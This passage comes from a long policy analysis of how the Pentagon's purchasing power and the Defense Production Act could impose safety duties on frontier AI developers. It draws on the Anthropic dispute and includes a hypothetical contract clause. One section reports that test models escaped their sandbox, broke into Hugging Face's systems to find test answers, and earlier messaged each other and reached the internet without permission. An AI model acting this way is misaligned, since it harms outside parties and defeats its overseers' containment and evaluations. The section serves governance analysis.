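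A more recent case, *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), helps developers. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites expressing a message she rejected. Anthropic could argue that its choices about what Claude will and will not help with express the company's values. The government would answer that the Pentagon wanted a tool for its own use, and that nobody would mistake a classified model's answer for Anthropic's opinion. The speech argument is worth making against an order to retrain the model. It is weak against a demand for priority access, which does not change what the model expresses, and not much stronger against an order to remove a contract term.

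The argument about presidential power depends mostly on what Congress authorized. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike. Justice Hugo Black pointed out that Congress had allowed seizures under certain conditions, which Truman had not met. One of the laws he meant was the DPA's requisition title. A president who used Title I to take a model's weights would be reviving that power, which Congress chose not to renew when it expired in 1953. The Selective Service Act still allows the government to take over plants that refuse certain military orders, but Congress wrote it for factories and mines.

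The president has a stronger legal case if he only orders a service for the military. Title I largely lets him judge what national defense needs, and courts are reluctant to second-guess that judgment. The major questions doctrine, which some courts applied to the vaccine mandate, would also be a weak objection to a single order placed with one company, but a much stronger one if the president used the same statutory language to regulate the whole AI industry.

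### Could the Act impose safety duties?

The information power is the most useful part of the Act for AI safety. As long as the Act was in force, a new president could restore the reporting rule without asking Congress and extend it to incidents, security breaches and models that developers use only internally. The government could also inspect a developer's records to check its reports, a power the Pentagon rarely has under commercial contracts. Requiring every developer to run a particular test would be harder to defend, because section 705 authorizes the government to obtain information, while the test would create new information using the company's staff and computers.

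The Pentagon could use a rated order under the Defense Production Act to buy some safety work. It could order a model that has passed specified tests, or order testing from a company that already sells it. These orders would control only what the government receives, so a developer could still release an untested model to the public.

The regulation reserves the allocation power mainly for shortages that rated orders cannot solve. In April 2020, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep scarce medical masks in the country. The power allows the government to direct a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to divert its facilities to another purpose. Read without that restriction, this might cover an order to pause a training run and give the computers to the Navy.

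A pause ordered because a model is dangerous would have nothing to do with a shortage. The government could argue that a dangerous model threatens the national defense and that section 101 lets the president set conditions on how companies use their facilities. A court would probably reject this argument. In 2021 the Supreme Court refused to treat a broadly worded law on disease control as authority for a national ban on evictions, and using a supply law to decide when companies may train AI models would require a similarly broad reading. H.R. 7688, which is before the U.S. Congress, would narrow the power further by limiting control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days.

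Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competing companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. Developers could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities or coordinate tests, if the government found that this served the national defense. The government cannot use Section 708 to make a developer join. The section does not expire with the rest of the Act.

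## What it costs a developer to decline

Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act but never did, so developers can still decline the Pentagon's terms. The largest developers are hurt less by losing the contract than by how other customers react and what the government does next.

### The contract itself

Each of the 2025 agreements was worth at most $200 million over about two years, or $100 million a year. In February 2026, when Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" term, its annualized revenue was roughly $14 billion, according to Particle News. The agreement could therefore have supplied at most 0.7 percent of its revenue. The actual share was probably far lower, because the Pentagon committed only about $2 million at signing.

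Annualized revenue, or "run rate", is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. No auditor checks it, and it can mislead when sales change quickly. Reported revenue for past periods is more reliable. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion, from an audited statement that reached the public through a journalist. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025.

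| Company and period | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run rate in February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026, scaled to a year | $44 billion | 0.2% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | 0.8% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $403 billion | 0.02% |

Anthropic gets less than 1 percent of its annual revenue from all its government contracts, according to its stock market listing prospectus, as described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That figure appears to leave out sales to private companies that use Claude in government work.

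### What Anthropic expected to lose

In March 2026, Anthropic's executives gave the courts much larger estimates. They expected to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. If defense contractors also cut ties, more than half a billion dollars in expected annual public sector revenue would be at risk. Anthropic also feared losing 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that its total 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even the low end of that total revenue estimate is about 20 times the most Anthropic could have earned from the agreement in a year.

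The largest estimate was for a case in which the government enforced everything it had announced, including Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" between military contractors and Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon, and Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 sales through their cloud businesses, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. If both companies had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic would have lost that sales channel.

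More than 100 business customers had already contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and a financial services company had paused negotiations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

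Civilian agencies moved faster than contractors. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of President Trump's post, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from the AI platform it runs for other agencies. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). None of these agencies had been involved in the argument over military use.

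On March 5, four days before Anthropic sued, its chief executive told customers that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). The court filings were less reassuring, but the two accounts are compatible because the statement concerned what the designation legally covered, while the filings concerned how frightened customers might behave. Still, Anthropic had reason to understate the danger when it was trying to calm customers and to overstate it when it was seeking an injunction.

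### What happened to its business

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after Hegseth announced the exclusion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year grew from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later.

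Investors were not deterred either. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of about $965 billion in May and was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that bought another $26 billion of its stock privately. All three had accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term for their own products and evidently did not expect owning part of Anthropic to hurt their defense business.

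Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. About $72.4 billion of it came from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, whose recorded cost to the company rose as its stock became more valuable. The net loss is therefore not a measure of the damage from declining.

Anthropic's growth is evidence about the cost of a narrow ban, but it gives very little information about what a lasting boycott by every military contractor would have done. Judge Lin blocked the broad measures on March 26, less than a month after Hegseth announced them, and the designation that survived covers only work on Pentagon contracts.

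Demand for AI was also rising for reasons unconnected to the Pentagon. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, was already bringing in billions of dollars in annualized revenue, according to Lightsource. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, and nobody can observe the customers who quietly chose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit's reference to the company's rising valuation is therefore a weak reply to Anthropic's claim of reputational harm.

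A shortage of computing power probably reduced Anthropic's financial loss. By early June, customers wanted more of its service than it could easily provide. A company in that position can give a lost customer's capacity to someone else, so it loses less revenue than the canceled contract suggests. A developer with idle servers couldn't offset the loss this way.

The dispute may even have attracted some customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on February 28, the day after Hegseth's announcement. The timing suggests that publicity or sympathy helped, but most people who download a free app never pay for it, and any added revenue was probably small compared with revenue from businesses.

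Growth slowed to about 45 percent in the third quarter. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown mainly to dissatisfaction with some of Anthropic's models and to stronger competition, and mentions claims of a seasonal dip. It does not attribute the slowdown to the designation. In June, the Commerce Department separately restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying, and the department later lifted the restrictions. The public evidence does not establish that the Pentagon dispute led to this order, so its effects should not be counted as a consequence of refusal.

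The clearest lasting loss is in military work. By mid-June, the Pentagon reported that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had spent years building its position in government. It was the first frontier developer on the Pentagon's classified networks, and in June 2025 Claude had received the highest security approvals for cloud services that handle unclassified government information. Executives had projected annual public-sector revenue of several billion dollars within five years. A court victory would not restore the experience and relationships that Anthropic had, and competitors can now build their own.

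The prospectus also warns investors that harm could continue however the litigation ends, because customers may delay purchases, avoid Anthropic or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A prospectus has to list many things that may never happen, so this warning is not evidence that customers are leaving. Extra contract protection is still a plausible cost, since a bank that builds its software on Claude could reasonably ask who would pay to rebuild it if a new government order made the model unusable.

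### Google and Project Maven

Google refused military work eight years earlier, with much milder consequences. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software as a subcontractor. When this became widely known inside the company in early 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned.

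In June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI principles promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that they hoped the work might grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger sum was less than 0.2 percent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue.

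Google also dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said the work might conflict with its new principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Missing out on JEDI could have been the most expensive consequence of Google's position, but the Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021 after years of litigation. In December 2022, Google won a place on the replacement contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

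After Google left Project Maven, other companies took over the work, and Palantir became the main supplier. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. Google's departure perhaps delayed some of the work but did not stop it.

Google's position changed more than the Pentagon's. In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. It signed one of the $200 million agreements that July and accepted the "any lawful use" term for classified work in April 2026. By then it was competing with other developers for military business, and a permanent refusal would have left that market to them.

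Officials and politicians criticized Google in 2018, but the government didn't designate it a security risk or tell other agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon had less reason to retaliate, because Google let a small contract expire and the military did not yet rely on its software. Anthropic's model was already part of classified systems during a war, and the company refused a term that Hegseth wanted from every supplier. The two administrations also had different views on how to treat a reluctant company, so the Pentagon's dependence on the product cannot explain the whole difference in treatment.

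A developer also has to consider the employees it might lose by accepting. A 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly three-quarters of 160 American AI professionals felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Respondents were less comfortable with battlefield uses than with humanitarian ones. The Google employees who protested were probably in the minority, but a frontier developer depends on a small number of researchers that competitors would gladly hire, so even a few resignations can hurt it.

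### Leaving only part of the way

A developer can also keep selling to the Pentagon without letting the Pentagon's conditions affect the rest of its business. Four arrangements would each block a different kind of condition.

| Arrangement | Precedent it would defeat | What could still reach the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate government subsidiary | Part B of section 889, which binds the company that signs | Conditions that name affiliates, such as the ban on sharing lobbyists with listed Chinese companies |
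| Government-only model | The "unbiased AI" rules, as a way to change the public model | Rules on the whole company, and disputes about how the government uses the model |
| Sale through a reseller | Section 1513 on AI security, which covers companies with a Pentagon agreement | Bans on named products, and any terms the reseller demands |
| Other transaction agreement (OT) | The standard clauses behind section 889 and CMMC | Whatever the Pentagon insists on writing in |

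A separate subsidiary works when the condition concerns equipment or conduct that the parent can keep out of the subsidiary. It does little against an exclusion, because officials can exclude the whole corporate group. Hegseth's letter to Anthropic, for example, covered the products of the company's subsidiaries and affiliates.

**A government-only model** lets a developer satisfy military customers without changing what it sells to the public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. A version adapted to the customer would have avoided the problem. But a special model could not settle Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over which uses their contract allowed. Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon with Claude Gov when that dispute began.

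A reseller can take on the security and reporting duties that come with a government contract, but the developer then knows much less about how the customer uses its model and is still exposed if the government bans its product. The designation applied to Claude even inside Palantir's Maven Smart System.

An OT gives a developer the best chance to negotiate terms, including a right to leave, but that freedom is limited when the customer has other suppliers. Three of the four developers that signed OTs in 2025 still agreed to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term.

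Alder, the imaginary developer, could combine these methods by having a subsidiary sell a special model under an OT. Few of the Pentagon's existing conditions would then affect Alder's main business. The arrangement would cost money to maintain, and a smaller company might find it cheaper to accept the conditions or leave the market.

### Why commercial firms stay away

Many companies decline defense work for practical rather than ethical reasons. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 12 companies that did little or no business with the Pentagon what deterred them. They mentioned slow and complicated purchasing, unstable budgets, inexperienced contracting staff, government-specific contract terms, and the risk of losing control of their intellectual property.

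One of a dozen companies that spoke to the GAO said a Pentagon proposal had taken 25 full-time employees, 12 months and millions of dollars, while a similar commercial proposal had taken three part-time employees, two months and thousands of dollars. A dozen companies cannot represent the whole economy, and this example may be extreme, but it shows why a firm with plenty of private customers might not bother to bid.

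The GAO also found that the number of small businesses receiving Pentagon contracts fell by 43 percent between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, although the total value of their contracts rose. These figures don't show how many firms chose to leave. The Pentagon was combining smaller purchases into larger contracts over the same period, so some companies probably lost the work or had nothing suitable to bid for.

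Easier terms can bring in new companies. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, 2021) examines an Air Force program that began to let small firms propose their own ideas instead of answering detailed specifications. The open competitions attracted younger firms and more first-time applicants. Winning one made a company more likely to raise venture capital, while winning a conventional competition had no comparable effect. This suggests that commercial firms are more interested in working with the Pentagon when it buys something close to what they already want to build.

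Anthropic's treatment adds a political risk to these older complaints. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that technology companies would reconsider whether government business was worth the risk if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a security designation. The associations reported terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members that might have to rebuild products containing Claude. They were arguing for one side in a lawsuit and gave no figures. Their prediction has not come true among the largest developers, most of which have expanded their military work since February.

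### When refusal is cheap

A developer loses least by refusing before its first sale to the Pentagon. At that point it has no military revenue at stake, its model is not part of any weapons or intelligence system, and officials can buy from someone else without disruption. A developer whose model is already in those systems has more bargaining power because the Pentagon needs time to replace it, but for the same reason its refusal is more likely to provoke a threat.

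The risk of declining also depends on where a developer's other revenue comes from. A company that sells mostly to large businesses could lose customers, because many of them have some connection to the Pentagon and may drop a supplier that complicates their own contracts. A chatbot company with millions of individual subscribers can ignore the wishes of defense contractors. Dependence on a few cloud companies adds to the risk, unless those companies have their own reasons to resist government pressure. Amazon and Google, for example, had a great deal to lose from cutting off Anthropic, which buys a very large amount of computing from them.

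The law now makes refusal riskier than it was for Google. As long as the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a developer from military work over the limits it trains into its model. A company like Anthropic, which gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from government, can tolerate the legal exclusion, but it has more to fear from customers who can't tell what the ban covers.

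Suppose a start-up has annual revenue of $30 million, including $10 million from a Pentagon contract and $8 million from integrators that build military software. If it refuses a new term and the Pentagon designates it, it could lose 60 percent of its revenue within months. It would also have to pay for a lawsuit while its income was falling. Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after suing, but the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld was still in force more than eight months after Hegseth signed it. A start-up with half a year's cash might close before the courts ruled.

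A start-up whose customers are all hospitals could refuse the Pentagon's conditions at almost no cost, so small companies are not always easier to control through procurement than large ones. The most exposed are those that specialized in defense, and they have usually accepted that the Pentagon will set most of the terms.

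## Whether a contract clause could carry a frontier safety rule

The Pentagon's published contract terms do not oblige a developer to protect or test models that the Pentagon does not buy. The following clause would. It is hypothetical, invented to find out how much support the precedents give to such a rule:

> Any company that sells AI to the Pentagon must secure the weights of all its frontier models, test each one for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whether or not the Pentagon uses the model.

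### Proposals that come close

The closest proposal is S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill covers companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. These companies must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

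These companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights. They would also report thefts, sabotage and "concerning" model behavior, such as unprompted autonomous actions, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident and seven days to report a material vulnerability. They would certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Neither account of the bill mentions a minimum level of security or a required test, and the bill's guidance on insider threats is voluntary.

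The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged President Trump in May to make federal contracts conditional on a government evaluation of a developer's models and a "greenlight for release" (*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, 2026). Representative Jackson of Texas proposed a much weaker measure for the annual defense bill, under which the Pentagon would issue security guidance that AI contractors would not have to follow (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

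### Authority and the company that signs

Congress could enact the hypothetical clause. Section 889 is a good precedent because it makes a company's general conduct a condition of federal contracts.

A president acting alone would have the most trouble imposing the testing duty, because the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning in the vaccine case would probably rule it out for models the government never buys. The other two duties are easier to connect to a purchase, because Alder, the imaginary developer, uses much of the same code and many of the same methods in the models it sells and the ones it keeps, and an incident may reveal a weakness in the product the Pentagon uses.

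An agency could start with something milder. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize a licensing system, but Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that agencies could make participation a condition of sale. They might first give credit to bidders that take part and later require all of them to do so. FedRAMP, the approval program for cloud services, similarly began as White House guidance, became a practical requirement and was then written into statute.

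The first drafting problem is that "all its frontier models" covers only the models of the company that signs. As with section 889, a subsidiary that trains no models could sign without changing anything. The clause should instead cover every frontier model that the contractor or any company under common control develops. The ban on sharing lobbyists with listed Chinese companies is a precedent, since it extends to a contractor's corporate group.

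S. 5601 counts affiliates' research spending toward the size threshold for coverage, so a developer can't avoid coverage by splitting itself up. The Pentagon's regulations would still have to make someone answerable for the affiliate that trains the models.

### When the developer sells through someone else

Suppose Alder sells only to a cloud company, and an integrator uses the cloud company's service to build a tool for the Pentagon. Section 889's ban on using Huawei equipment would not apply to Alder, because it binds only the prime contractor. The Department of Energy's clause on "unbiased AI" is a better model because, as Tillipman notes, it flows down to subcontractors at every tier.

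Even so, the integrator would have to persuade Alder to change how it handles all of its models to satisfy the integrator's own customer. GSA gave up a similar attempt and limited the duties it imposed to suppliers that handle government data. That limit makes sense for a rule about data, but it would defeat a rule meant to cover models the government never uses.

S. 5601 instead covers the integrator if it builds on a large developer's model. The integrator might then have to tell the Pentagon who can access Alder's weights, even though it has no way of knowing.

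Tillipman expects federal requirements to spread down the supply chain because companies that certify compliance will demand matching promises from their suppliers. This is likely to work when the supplier needs the business. It would not work on a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, because a contractor that uses the weights has no purchase contract that could include the promise.

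### Checking compliance

Under the Pentagon's CMMC program, self-assessment failed and outside assessment stalled, which is discouraging for the security duty. Section 1513 is a better starting point because it covers model weights, though it does not settle who should check compliance.

The testing duty has a more basic problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Alder could truthfully certify that it tested a model, but no one could establish that the tests were good enough.

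The government also has few people who could evaluate models against such a clause. The Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. But in *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic work and calls for at least $100 million a year. *Governance as a “Blocker”* reports that the Pentagon's contracting staff is shrinking and that Hegseth's AI strategy gave them no method for evaluating criteria such as a model's objectivity.

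A narrower duty would be much easier to check. The clause could require Alder to give CAISI access to each frontier model at least 30 days before release. Whether Alder did this would be a simple factual question, like whether a contractor uses Huawei switches, so a false certification could support a False Claims Act case. But Alder would comply just by submitting the model, whatever CAISI found. A rule that let CAISI block the release would be stronger, but it would be the licensing system that the June order says it does not authorize.

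### Penalties, waivers and exit

Ordinary contract penalties would have little effect on a frontier developer. The Pentagon committed roughly $2 million to each 2025 agreement at signing. If a court treated that amount as the government's loss, triple damages would come to about $6 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. Exclusion from federal work is a more serious threat, mainly because of how other customers might react.

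The government already has a policy of ending contracts over a supplier's general conduct. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, where the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. Breaking Defense describes the targets as companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. Although NSPM-11 has the opposite purpose, a later president could apply the same penalty to developers that neglect safety.

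The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of section 4713, the supply chain law used against Anthropic, might also help support a safety rule. A developer whose poor security lets an outsider tamper with the model it delivers fits that statute better than one that openly limits how customers may use its model. But the statute is about the government's purchases, so it would be a poor basis for punishing a developer that fails to test a purely commercial model.

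Earlier bans allowed waivers, and a safety clause would probably need them too. NSPM-11 caps waivers at one year and requires reports to two presidential advisers, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Breaking Defense reports that NSPM-11 also allows a waiver for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, despite the company's exclusion. This is a bad precedent for a safety rule, because officials are most likely to waive conditions for the models they most want, and highly capable models are also the ones that most need testing. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the Pentagon to publish each waiver and by putting the safety duties in a statute, since Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements.

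Alder could also refuse the clause and give up its Pentagon business, which is a very small share of revenue for the largest developers. The clause would then have no effect on its models. The risk to the Pentagon is that several developers refuse at the same time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* made a similar argument about GSA's draft, recommending a short list of basic protections that leaves out the terms most likely to make the government lose access to frontier AI.

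Leaving is harder once the military depends on a model. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that NSPM-11 bars companies from disabling, degrading or modifying such a system without the government's approval. The restriction protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but it could conflict with the safety clause. If Alder found a dangerous flaw in a model already in use, it would have to report the flaw and then wait for permission to fix it.

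### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how much depends on the clause's wording. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that only the company's staff could use. In an update to its first public statement about the attack, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release that model. The company had deliberately run the tests with weaker safeguards than its products have.

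A clause limited to delivered services would almost certainly not have covered the attack, which OpenAI says did not affect customers' data or how its products worked. GSA's clause, for example, excludes certain internal systems that a contractor neither delivers to the government nor lets it use, according to Legal 500. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, also took part in the attack. If the Pentagon was buying that model, a clause covering it wherever it runs might have applied to its part in the attack, but not to the much larger part played by the research model.

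The company-wide clause would have covered more, though less than one might expect:

- **Securing weights.** OpenAI's summary describes stolen credentials and data, not stolen weights. The agents did gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which might breach a strict security standard. Most such standards are written with human intruders in mind. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier Gillibrand bill, defines incidents more carefully and includes a model's own attempts to reach systems that hold weights.
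- **Testing before release.** This duty would not have applied to the research model, because OpenAI was not going to release it. The attack happened during just the sort of test that the clause demands.
- **Reporting incidents.** The attack was plainly a serious incident, so this duty would have applied. The harder question is when.

In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. If that counted as a serious incident, OpenAI should have reported it within three days. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. A report on that problem, due by July 8, would have described a fault in a software package server. OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack until July 20. If the three days ran from then,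 the clause would have added nothing, because OpenAI told the public the next day.

The clause therefore has to define a serious incident and specify whose knowledge of it starts the reporting period. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that defining an incident is difficult, since the government still had no settled definition four years after Congress passed a similar reporting law for critical infrastructure. A definition that covers every unauthorized internet connection would overwhelm the Pentagon with reports. One that applies only when executives recognize a danger would reward a company for not looking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI overlooked.

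An early report would not necessarily have stopped the attack either, because the hypothetical clause gives the Pentagon no power to halt a test. The clause also doesn't require a model to be kept contained during testing, and the failure was in containment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding containment language to the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate advanced AI, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

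Outside investigators learned a great deal afterwards, but OpenAI set the scope of their work. It asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warning signs in May and June. A good clause would let the government or an independent investigator choose which records to examine.

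### The case for governing through purchases

Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company, argues that governments should use purchasing to shape military AI instead of waiting for new laws. Her *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's institute for the law of war, points out that engineers choose training data, software design and tests early, and that these choices are expensive to reverse. A government that puts legal requirements into its tender can influence those choices before a company starts work.

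She would make compliance with the law of war a condition of bidding and give bidders extra credit for qualities such as traceability. Contracts would also require suppliers to accept new reviews and make changes when an update significantly alters a system. If several large buyers set similar requirements, companies might apply them to all their products to avoid building separate versions.

This argument is persuasive for a targeting system that a company designs for an army. It is weaker for a frontier model, because the developer has usually trained the model for commercial customers before the Pentagon asks for anything. The Pentagon can still influence the next model, but only if its business matters enough to the developer.

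Purchasing standards have spread to commercial products before. Under section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, federal agencies must buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Tillipman describes how other buyers began to ask for the same documentation and vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions. Testing might spread in the same way if Alder sells one model to everyone. Better security for a model that Alder keeps to itself is less likely to spread, since private customers gain little from paying for it.

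Supporters also cite speed and expertise. An agency can change its contract terms in weeks, while Congress may take years to pass a law. But the quickest methods, such as a memorandum, are also the easiest to undo, and an elaborate program such as CMMC can take years too. Defense and intelligence agencies know a lot about protecting secrets from foreign spies, which is very useful for securing model weights but helps less in deciding whether a chatbot is safe for the public.

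### The case against regulation by contract

Tillipman is the leading critic of what she calls "regulation by contract". She argues that agreements between the government and individual suppliers bind only those who sign and lack the public debate and durability of a statute. They are also a poor way to restrain the government itself, because officials interpret the terms and a supplier's remedies usually come too late.

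The hypothetical clause would avoid part of this criticism because it restrains the developer, not the government. Tillipman thinks procurement is very effective at making suppliers comply. In that case, she objects that outsiders cannot see or challenge the standard. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered". A developer that lost business as a result could challenge the visible contract terms, but perhaps not the test behind them.

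She would publish the testing method and accredit independent testers, but keep the test questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. That is a sensible compromise, and the government seems to be moving away from it. She cites a report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was developing secret safety measures with companies that wanted to keep their federal contracts. A secret measure may work, but neither the public nor a competitor can tell whether the government applies it fairly.

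A president can also revoke a contract clause overnight if no statute requires it, as happened with the 1965 order on discrimination. NSPM-11 likewise replaced earlier limits on military AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned the president in its letter that a successor could reverse the current order on testing just as easily.

The buyer's interests are a deeper problem. Hegseth's AI strategy shows that the Pentagon wants capable models quickly. It has good reasons to keep foreign spies away from a developer's weights, but less reason to welcome a test that delays a model it wants to use.

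The Pentagon may also be in a dispute with a company whose models it has to review. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that government reviewers recuse themselves when their agency is in litigation or a contract dispute with the developer. Under that rule, Pentagon staff could not have reviewed Anthropic's models for most of 2026.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argues that neither a defense secretary nor a company's chief executive should set these rules. If Anthropic refuses a use, the Pentagon can buy from a competitor, so only legislation can restrain the government regardless of its supplier or who is president. He writes about military use of AI, but the same reasoning applies to safety rules for developers, because a developer that leaves the defense market is still bound by law but no longer by a contract clause.

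Congress can also legislate through purchasing, as it did with section 889, and Rozenshtein suggests it could specify what suppliers must build into the AI they sell to the government. The more important choice is whether to cover only those suppliers or all frontier developers. Sexton wants mandatory review of every frontier model before release, because developers can leave a voluntary system at any time. Americans for Responsible Innovation has moved in the same direction. Three months after its letter, it published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for a federal regulator whose safety standards could never fall below a level already set.

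The FRONTIER Act would also apply outside government contracts. Private auditors would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could suspend the model even during development. The Act would therefore cover an internal research model like OpenAI's, which most contract terms would not. However, Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe enough for the public.

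Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. If lawmakers do not pass that bill and S. 5601 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again.
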